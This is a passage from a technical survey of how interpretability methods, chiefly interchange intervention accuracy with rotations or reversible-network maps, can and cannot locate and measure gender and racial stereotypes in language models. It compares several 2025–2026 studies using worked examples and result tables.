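To see how the proof works, suppose there are only two texts, one about a technician and one about a nurse, and each activation has two coordinates. The map assigns each text a code and puts it in both coordinates, so the activation for the technician text becomes (1, 1) and the one for the nurse text becomes (2, 2). According to the hypothesis, the first coordinate holds the stereotype.

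Swapping the first coordinate from the nurse text into the technician text gives (2, 1). No ordinary text has this code, so the researcher can choose which activation it turns into when the map is reversed. The code also identifies both texts, so the researcher can work out the counterfactual label and choose an activation that makes the model output that label.

| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Answer chosen for the usual stereotype | Answer chosen for the reverse stereotype |
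|---|---|---|---|---|
| technician | nurse | (2, 1) | she | he |
| nurse | technician | (1, 2) | he | she |

Either choice gives an IIA of 1 on these pairs, although the two hypotheses contradict each other. To reach this score, the model needs only two distinct activations and the ability to write both pronouns.

Even if the list of texts is infinite, there are enough real numbers to use as codes. There are also enough activations for each answer, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't change the answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

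The construction requires the network to solve the task only when the base and source are the same text, because the code is then an ordinary one and the map has to return the original activation. When the texts differ, the construction works even on a network that has learned nothing.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Training may fail to find an alignment map that exists in theory. To test how well training finds such maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used a reversible network, a neural network in which every step has an exact inverse, as the alignment map. They first applied it to the four-object matching task from the original DAS experiments.

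In trained networks, rotations scored much lower in the third layer, as in the original study. When the map was a reversible network, scores were close to 100% in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. In networks with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80% in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John handing a drink to Mary. The hypothesis has one variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learn the task, but all four reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

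They then followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network scored almost perfectly from the start. One- and two-layer versions reached perfect scores only later. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

This pattern suggests that rotations measure something the model has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so a rotation may itself do part of the task.

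The perfect scores in untrained models were on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in the map's training data. When the test used entirely different names, even a flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

### What rotations assume

The proof depends on choosing where each swapped activation ends up. With a rotation, the researcher chooses only the subspace, and the swap formula then fixes the result. A search over rotations can fail, so a high score carries some information. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the stereotype and race scores of Trinley and colleagues, Nguyen and Tan, and Zur, which all come from rotations.

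Sutter, Minder and colleagues provide better evidence that rotations can distinguish hypotheses. They trained networks to use a known algorithm. Let P, Q and R each be true if a particular pair of objects matches. The algorithms "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The table gives the approximate IIA from the second layer onward.

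| Algorithm built into the network | Hypothesis tested | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identify the right algorithm in both networks, whereas every algorithm passes with the reversible network. Even with rotations, though, the wrong algorithm scores 0.65 or 0.75 on pairs where making no swap should score about 0.5. Some success is expected, because the two algorithms share much of their logic. Llama's 72–74% for race and Zur's 0.76 for occupations are in or near this range, so scores of that size don't rule out a related but different hypothesis.

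Using rotations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a model stores each variable in a subspace. If the hypothesis is false, a rotation can miss a stereotype that the model uses. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*, each either 1 or −1, and the model writes "he" if they have the same sign and "she" if they don't. Among pairs of texts with different stereotypes, swapping the activations' components along any single direction gives the right answer at most half the time.

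A non-linear map solves the problem. If the new coordinates are *h₁h₂* and *h₂*, the first coordinate holds the stereotype and swapping it always works. The more flexible map is the correct one in this example, so banning such maps would exclude the right answer. Rotations may miss real variables, but unrestricted maps find variables that aren't there, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

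It is uncertain how often language models store variables this way. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use such representations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite as evidence against linearity that some models place the days of the week on a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that the intervention swaps it whole. Linearity seems a reasonable working assumption for something as simple as a default pronoun, though a low score can't test it.

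### How much a rotation can memorise

Rotations are less flexible than reversible networks, but in a large model they still have many adjustable parameters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes DAS as learning only the matrix of subspace directions. The race study used a 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,048-dimensional activation, for which this matrix has 500 × 2,048 = 1,024,000 entries. Because many matrices describe the same subspace, 500² of these parameters are redundant, which leaves 774,000.

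With 2,000 training pairs, there would be 387 parameters for every pair, and each pair supplies only a "Yes" or a "No". With so many parameters, a high score on the training pairs is nearly worthless as evidence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used their reversible network to test the hypothesis that a network simply copies the first object it receives. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training data when it had 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million.

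Testing on new pairs shows whether a rotation has memorised the training pairs. If Gemma's rotation had, it would score around 50% on the test pairs instead of 84–85%. However, new pairs often contain names or occupations from the training pairs, and a rotation can memorise those too.

Suppose a study uses one sentence for each of 60 occupations, and each of the model's activations has 4,096 numbers. Unless the 60 activations line up in some special way, some direction separates the "he" occupations from the "she" occupations. This is true even if the researcher assigns the pronouns by tossing a coin, because 60 points in a space with so many dimensions can be separated however they are split into two groups.

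For a high IIA, the swap has to change the answer as well as use a direction that separates the occupations. A rotation could achieve this by combining that direction with one that controls the pronoun, as in the examples of inactive pathways. New sentences about the same 60 occupations might not expose the error, but new occupations would, because the coin tosses for the first 60 give no basis for predicting the next one. The corresponding test for race would use applicants whose names never appeared in training, much like the test with new names that the untrained Pythia model failed.

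### Controls with random weights

Repeating the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights is a useful check for rotations too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that earlier studies sometimes found above-chance scores in such models.

None of the comparisons described so far tests whether a trained search can create an effect of its own. Nguyen and Tan took their random subspaces from the trained model, so their comparison tests only whether the race subspace is selective. Vig and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, but their method had no trained search.

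Nguyen and Tan's race labels come from the model itself, and labels from a random network would reflect no learned association with race. For a random control, the researcher should therefore keep the trained model's labels and test whether the search can make the random network reproduce them. A pronoun study could likewise keep the trained model's table of default pronouns. Both controls are most informative on new names or occupations, where success can't come from memorising the ones used in training.

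### The appeal to generalisation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but interpret it differently, comparing it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that a loose enough definition of computation makes nearly any physical system count as running nearly any program. Some philosophers responded by requiring the parts of the system to have the same causal structure as the program. The new theorem is a stronger challenge because alignment maps already meet that requirement.

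They still accept that a network matched by a contrived map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. The map lets a researcher control the output, since it specifies which change to the activation corresponds to each change in the algorithm. In their view, such a match may lack explanatory value, which depends on whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs.

Their example is a child who can solve the four-object matching task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails with arrows never had the general method, even if that method described the original answers well. For networks, they cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's performance on altered tasks. A price-comparison task, for example,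 could be altered by changing the currency.

The result with new names supports this criterion, since it separated the trained model from the untrained one when ordinary test sentences didn't. Their suggestion that contrived maps are mainly a theoretical concern has weaker support. They say that Sutter, Minder and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks, which is true for the hypothesis about copying the first object. But for the sentences with two names, training found maps that scored 100% on new sentences in models that had learned nothing.

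Prediction is also a hard test for the race results, since swaps in Gemma's hiring subspace scored near chance on admissions. The subspace helps explain how Gemma makes hiring decisions, but it isn't a general representation of race that would predict its decisions on other tasks.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on every possible pair may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true.

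They tried two candidate algorithms and searched every group of neurons for those that could hold the intermediate steps. After removing redundant versions, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, and both algorithms had at least one. In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four had perfect mappings.

These four explanations overlap somewhat. Two combine "A and B" with "A or B" and differ mainly in where they place the negations, so a person might regard them as the same method. The number of locations is harder to dismiss. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. The search covered only groups of neurons, and including rotations would have added more candidates.

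Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns a vast number of tasks. But a language model is also far larger than any of these networks, which might increase the number of valid explanations. The general point doesn't depend on size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and causal model is not unique.

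In a study of stereotypes, a perfect score would show that a subspace can play the role the hypothesis gives it. To call it *the* stereotype subspace, a researcher would also have to search for other subspaces that score equally well and test rival hypotheses on the same pairs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is only to predict or control the output.

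Missing a location can still matter. If a model encodes gender in two locations and a researcher sets the value in only one, later layers may still use the other. This could be one reason the man's and woman's sentences in Zur's experiment still received different joy ratings after the intervention.

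## Whether the score measures a stereotype

Suppose a subspace has a high IIA, the score stays high on new names and occupations, and the swap uses the model's own pathway. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't make IIA a measure of stereotype. Such a measure should be higher for a model that stereotypes more. It should respond to an association between a group and an attribute, not just to the model's recognition of the group. Ideally, it would also detect an association that a particular prompt keeps out of the model's answers, and it should broadly agree with other measures of the same stereotype.

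### The size of the bias

Nguyen and Tan measured both IIA and the size of the racial bias in the same two models. For each set of qualifications, they compared the model's decisions under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The BiasScore is

BiasScore = (100/*N*) · Σᵢ σ(*D*(*qᵢ*, Asian), *D*(*qᵢ*, Black), *D*(*qᵢ*, Latino), *D*(*qᵢ*, White))

where *D*(*qᵢ*, Asian) is the decision on qualifications *qᵢ* under an Asian name, σ is the standard deviation, and *N* is the number of sets of qualifications. The standard deviation is 0 if all four decisions agree, 0.43 if one differs from the other three, and 0.5 if they split evenly. The BiasScore therefore runs from 0 to 50, and it also sets limits on how often the name changed the decision. The third column below gives these limits, calculated from the published scores.

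| Model and task | BiasScore | Share of applications where the name mattered | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 17–20% | 84% |
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 27–31% | 85% |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 28–33% | 72% or 74% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 54–62% | 72% or 74% |

In hiring, the name affected Llama's decisions about three times as often as Gemma's, yet Gemma had the higher IIA. Four results from two models can't establish a general relationship, but they show that a higher IIA need not mean more bias. The comparison is also imperfect because the models' prompts differed. For hiring, Gemma was told to be very selective, while Llama was told not to be too harsh because the company was on a hiring streak.

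IIA can stay the same while the BiasScore changes. Suppose a model rates qualifications from −10 to 10, with every rating equally common. It adds *c* points for applicants from one group, subtracts *c* for applicants from another, and answers "Yes" if the total is above 0. If *c* is 1, the group changes the decision for 10% of applicants, and the BiasScore is 5. If *c* is 6, it changes the decision for 60%, and the BiasScore is 30. IIA is 1 in both cases, because swapping the part of the activation that holds the group always gives the answer the model would have given if the same applicant were from the other group.

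The way researchers choose pairs also prevents the score from measuring the size of the bias. Nguyen and Tan's balanced pairs are sensible for testing a subspace, but balancing means that the researchers, not the model, determine how often the name matters in the test.

Choosing pairs at random would make the raw score even more misleading. In the simple model, half of all random pairs would involve two different groups, so the label would differ from the original answer in 5% of pairs when *c* is 1 and in 30% when *c* is 6. A swap with no effect would therefore score 0.95 for the weakly biased model and 0.70 for the strongly biased one.

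The BiasScore is also flawed because it has no sign and counts any effect of the name, including effects unrelated to race. After race averaging, Gemma's hiring decisions still had a BiasScore of 5.31, which means that the name still changed the decision on 11–12% of applications, although the overall rates for the four groups were nearly equal.

IIA is more useful for deciding whether a subspace is a good place to intervene. Nguyen and Tan observe that subspaces with higher IIA also tended to reduce bias more. Race averaging also worked better in Gemma than in Llama, which fits this pattern. But the relationship is loose, since Gemma's hiring subspace reduced bias in admissions even though its IIA there was near chance. To measure the size of the bias, a researcher can report how often changing the name changes the answer in a random sample of applications, before balancing the pairs.

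### A demographic attribute or a stereotype

A model has to represent gender to continue "Sarah walked because" with "she". A gender subspace can therefore have a high IIA in a model with no stereotypes. If the same subspace also supports a stereotype, deleting it might remove both the stereotype and the legitimate use of gender.

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether the two can be separated in Gemma-2-9B. Their prompts listed eight words and asked the model to write a race or gender after each one. When the words were first names, the dataset supplied a correct label. When they were professions, such as "janitor" or "engineer", there was no correct label, and a skew towards one group was a sign of bias. They measured the skew for each profession with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

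skew = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of answers that name group *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the share if every group were named equally often. The published values appear to use base-2 logarithms. On that scale, a profession has a skew of 2 if the model always names the same one of four races for it, and a skew of 0 if the model names all four equally often.

Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and selected the top 100 in each layer, ranked either by their estimated effect on the predicted label or by their correlation with a demographic label. They also tried the features that appeared on both lists. They then set the selected features to zero and repeated the tasks.

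| Attribute | Features set to zero | Names labelled correctly | Skew for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | Largest effect on names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race | Strongest correlation on names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race | On both lists for names | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race | Largest effect on professions | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race | Strongest correlation on professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |
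| Gender | None | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender | Largest effect on names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender | Largest effect on professions | 87.3% | 0.662 |

The best intervention for race cut the skew by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. For gender, the best of the interventions shown cut the skew by 6% and slightly improved accuracy. Because most of the skew remained in both cases, the results support only partial separation between stereotyping and recognition, though Shan and Mueller conclude that the two use independent mechanisms. Removing the features most correlated with race on the profession task lowered accuracy on names by 14 points and slightly increased the skew.

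The effect also varied widely between professions, which the averages don't show. The best race intervention lowered the skew by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. In a related task, matching professions to levels of education, the same kind of intervention raised the bias by 75.5% because the model began answering "Bachelor" for jobs that usually require something else. When the prompt required the label before the word, removing high-effect features did little to reduce bias.

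Few of the features involved were explicitly about race or gender. Those with the largest effects responded mainly to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses these as indirect signs of competence. If so, a search for a race subspace could miss part of what produces a racial stereotype.

A model that labels every profession "White" gets the maximum skew even though it does not distinguish between professions. Part of the 34% reduction in skew could therefore come from a weaker general preference for one label. The stereotype scores for pronouns have the same weakness.

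The distinction matters more for IIA in some tasks than in others. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, race should have no effect on the answer, so a swap that reproduces the effect of race is evidence of bias even if the subspace encodes only race. The swap doesn't show why the model favours one group. The model might associate the group with weaker applicants, or follow a preference learned in later training. Since Gemma's race subspaces transferred poorly between tasks, a high score on one task doesn't even establish that the subspace encodes race in general.

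IIA could test the separation directly if the researcher included both kinds of task. Swapping a subspace specific to stereotypes should change the race the model assigns to a profession but not the race it assigns to a name. The evaluation would count any change on the names as a failure, just as the test for a city's continent penalises changes to the city's other attributes. The corresponding check for pronouns would be whether swapping the stereotype subspace preserves a pronoun already given in the text. Trinley and colleagues found overlap between their stereotype and group-binding subspaces, which suggests that some models would fail this check.

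### Associations that the answers do not reveal

A prompt change can remove nearly all visible bias without removing the association behind it. Nguyen and Tan added a sentence telling the models not to discriminate by race, gender or religion. Llama's hiring BiasScore fell from 26.79 to 1.79, mainly because the model now accepted about 99% of applicants. Race could still have made "Yes" more or less likely without changing the decision. In Gemma, the same sentence raised the BiasScore from 8.55 to 20.34.

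IIA reveals little about Llama's decisions under the new prompt if the labels come from a second run of the model. As with the jobs where Gemma showed little bias, the label nearly always matches the original answer, so a swap that does nothing would score close to 1.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for associations of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the models' activations on sentences from an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and on sentences from a novice. The difference between the averages, *e*, is the expertise direction. The expertise score of a new prompt is the component of its activation along that direction:

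*E* = *h* · *e*/‖*e*‖

In the first experiment, users asked work-related questions and described themselves, for example as a woman and a developer. Each model answered 100 questions for each of 20 professions, five times per demographic group. Fuentes and Mueller compared the expertise score with the reading level of the answer, which they calculated from sentence length, word length and the share of difficult words. They reasoned that a model would write more complex answers for someone it represented as an expert.

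Two checks support this interpretation of the direction. For nearly all professions, users who named a relevant profession scored higher on expertise than users who named an unrelated one. Moving the activations along the direction raised the reading level, and moving them the other way lowered it.

The expertise score varied with race and gender in cases where the reading level hardly changed, while socioeconomic status affected both. The differences didn't follow one familiar stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to Hispanic or Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. But according to the caption to the main results, there were no significant differences by gender or race, and it is unclear whether this applies to the expertise score, the reading level or both.

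In the second experiment, Fuentes and Mueller had the models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job based on 111 résumés, with names that suggested different races and genders. They moved the activations along the expertise direction and recorded the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model | Moved towards "novice" | Unchanged | Moved towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
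| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly can affect hiring decisions. But the experiment doesn't reveal a hidden demographic bias in them, because the expertise scores were almost the same for every group. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 34.94 for Black women, 35.05 for Black men, 34.91 for White women and 35.07 for White men. An appendix reports no significant demographic differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. This conflicts with the main text, which concludes that signals affecting hiring differ across groups even when hiring rates don't.

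The evidence for hidden associations therefore comes from the question task, and even that evidence is incomplete. For Llama, the intervention added or subtracted five times the difference between the expert and novice averages. A change that large affected the answer, but the much smaller differences between demographic groups might not. A better test would move each activation by exactly the difference between two groups and check whether any answers changed.

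IIA might detect a hidden association if the researcher used explicit labels. Suppose a model represents a stereotype with a number *s*, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, but later training added a correction *c*, which is −1 for men and 1 for women. The model accepts an applicant if *q* + *s* + *c* is positive, where *q* is the applicant's qualifications. Gender has no effect on its answers because *s* and *c* cancel out. If a man has *q* = 0.5, the total is 0.5 and the model accepts him. Copying only *s* from a woman's application makes the total −1.5, and the model rejects him, as expected if it encodes a stereotype against women.

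A false stereotype subspace can produce the same result. Copying *s* alone has a large effect, while copying *s* and *c* together has none. This difference between copying the part and copying the whole was the main warning sign of a swap that uses an artificial pathway. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need separate evidence of the correction, such as a prompt or a stage of training in which *c* is absent and the bias appears.

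A null result from IIA is also arguably correct. If a stereotype is an association that a model applies, then a model whose answers never change with gender isn't applying the stereotype on those inputs. The same may not be true of other prompts, since a few realistic details were enough to produce hiring gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

### A measure in bits

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, propose a way to measure a stereotype from a model's outputs alone. They show that the common method, which compares the probability of one phrase after two groups, can give contradictory results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average log probability per token of "are good at math" is −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", which suggests a stereotype in favour of girls. But "are bad at math" is also more likely after "Girls", at −2.78 compared with −3.26 after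 "Boys". Such contradictions affected 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested, depending on the model and language.

The solution is to use both phrases for both groups. For each group *g*, let *x* be the average log probability of the stereotyped attribute and *y* that of its opposite. The share given to the stereotyped attribute is

*q_g* = *eˣ*/(*eˣ* + *eʸ*)

If *p* is the average of these shares over *K* groups, the strength of the association is

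*I* = (1/*K*) · Σ [ *q_g* log₂(*q_g*/*p*) + (1 − *q_g*) log₂((1 − *q_g*)/(1 − *p*)) ]

*I* is the mutual information between group and attribute, or how much you learn about one by knowing the other. It can't exceed 1 bit, because there are only two attributes. In the example, the share for "good at math" is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, so *I* is about 0.001 bits. The model associates being good at math with boys only very slightly more than with girls.

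If the model gives both groups the same attribute with the same probability, *I* is 0, however strongly it prefers that attribute. The stereotype version of IIA doesn't have this property, as Qwen2.5-7B's near-universal default of "he" showed. The same quantity can be calculated from the default pronouns that Trinley and colleagues published, if each occupation is treated as a group and its default pronoun as certain. With three pronouns, the maximum is 1.58 bits. The table compares the result with IIA and with the drop in the mixture model's fit when the stereotype term is removed.

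| Language model | Information about the pronoun in the occupation | Drop in fit without the stereotype term | Best stereotype IIA in the layer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0 bits | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 bits | 0.056 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.41 bits | 0.016 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 bits | 0.023 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 bits | 0.003 | 0.74 |

Llama-3.1-8B's default pronoun varies the most between occupations, but its IIA is in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B's default pronoun hardly varies, yet it has the second-highest IIA. In these models, IIA does not measure how much the default pronoun depends on the occupation.

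IIA agrees better with the drop in fit. Across the six models with both measures, the rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. This is the study's best evidence that IIA tracks how much the stereotype hypothesis helps to explain a model's answers. But six models is a very small sample, and the correlation falls to 0.54 when the average IIA after full training is used instead of the IIA from the layer search. Both measures also use the same table of defaults, so a general preference for one pronoun can raise both.

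The measure in bits isn't a settled standard either. Stepanova and colleagues tested whether the probabilities behind it reflected known associations, such as ovens being hot, and they usually did. But when they split each stereotype's paraphrases into two random halves, the stereotype rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.62. Like other behavioural measures, this one can't show whether a model followed a stereotype or repeated another person's pronoun, but an intervention can test this.

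### Reading, influencing and changing a stereotype

Measures of a model's internal state don't always agree. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares three of them in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The tests cover six social categories, including age and disability, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one text, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. The question is who was uncomfortable with the phone, and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

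The researchers trained a probe to distinguish texts that ended with the stereotyped answer from those that ended with the correct one. They then estimated each layer's influence by multiplying the difference between two activations by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. This approximates the effect of activation patching without a separate run for each layer. The probe did best in the middle layers, while the estimated influence was greatest at the final layer in all three models. The distance between the two peaks was 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

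The late peak in influence isn't surprising, because the last layer's activation leads directly to the answer. The two methods also used different pairs of texts, so the size of the gap may not be specific to stereotypes. Still, the results are a reason not to choose the intervention layer by probe accuracy. DAS has an advantage because it chooses a subspace by the effect of swapping it, though this can favour a late layer where only the finished answer remains.

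Tumurchuluun and colleagues then deleted individual autoencoder features and measured the change in bias on a separate set of stereotypes. Of 139 features with a written description, 123 matched the social category used to select them, but deleting a feature could either increase or reduce bias. The average change was −0.055 with one set of autoencoders for Llama and +0.0002 with another. No feature had a stable effect across social categories, and only 6–18% had a stable effect across languages. A stereotype score for gender in English may therefore be a poor guide to stereotypes about age or disability, or to stereotypes in another language.

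*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found even smaller effects for single neurons. D'Souza selected neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations were much higher on stereotyped words than on contrasting ones. Turning off one neuron at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by an average of 0.01–0.03%. The largest reduction in the results table is 0.71%, though the text gives a limit of 2.38%. The effects may be small partly because neurons were selected by the ratio of their activations, and a neuron that is almost inactive on the contrasting word can have a very large ratio and still do very little.

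In a second experiment, D'Souza trained probes that distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 small and 80% in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probes' input reduced their accuracy to chance. Turning off the most important neurons in the language models themselves barely changed how often the models preferred the stereotyped sentence. That rate, which would be 50% if a model had no preference, fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

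D'Souza proposes that a stereotype corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, so turning off a few leaves most of it in place. For example, if the direction is (1, 1, 0, 0), the first two numbers of the activation (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3) average 1.0. Subtracting (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) lowers that average to 0.5, and later layers can still use what remains. The probe results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a probe on GPT-2's word embeddings alone did just as well. That probe may have been detecting the meanings of words such as "dirty" and "clean" rather than a stereotype.

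If the explanation is right, swapping subspaces is a better way to detect a stereotype than deleting single neurons. A swap replaces the whole component along the direction, so a researcher can detect a stereotype even if no neuron has a noticeable effect by itself. This advantage applies only at the layer and token position of the swap, because later layers can still get the same information from other tokens.
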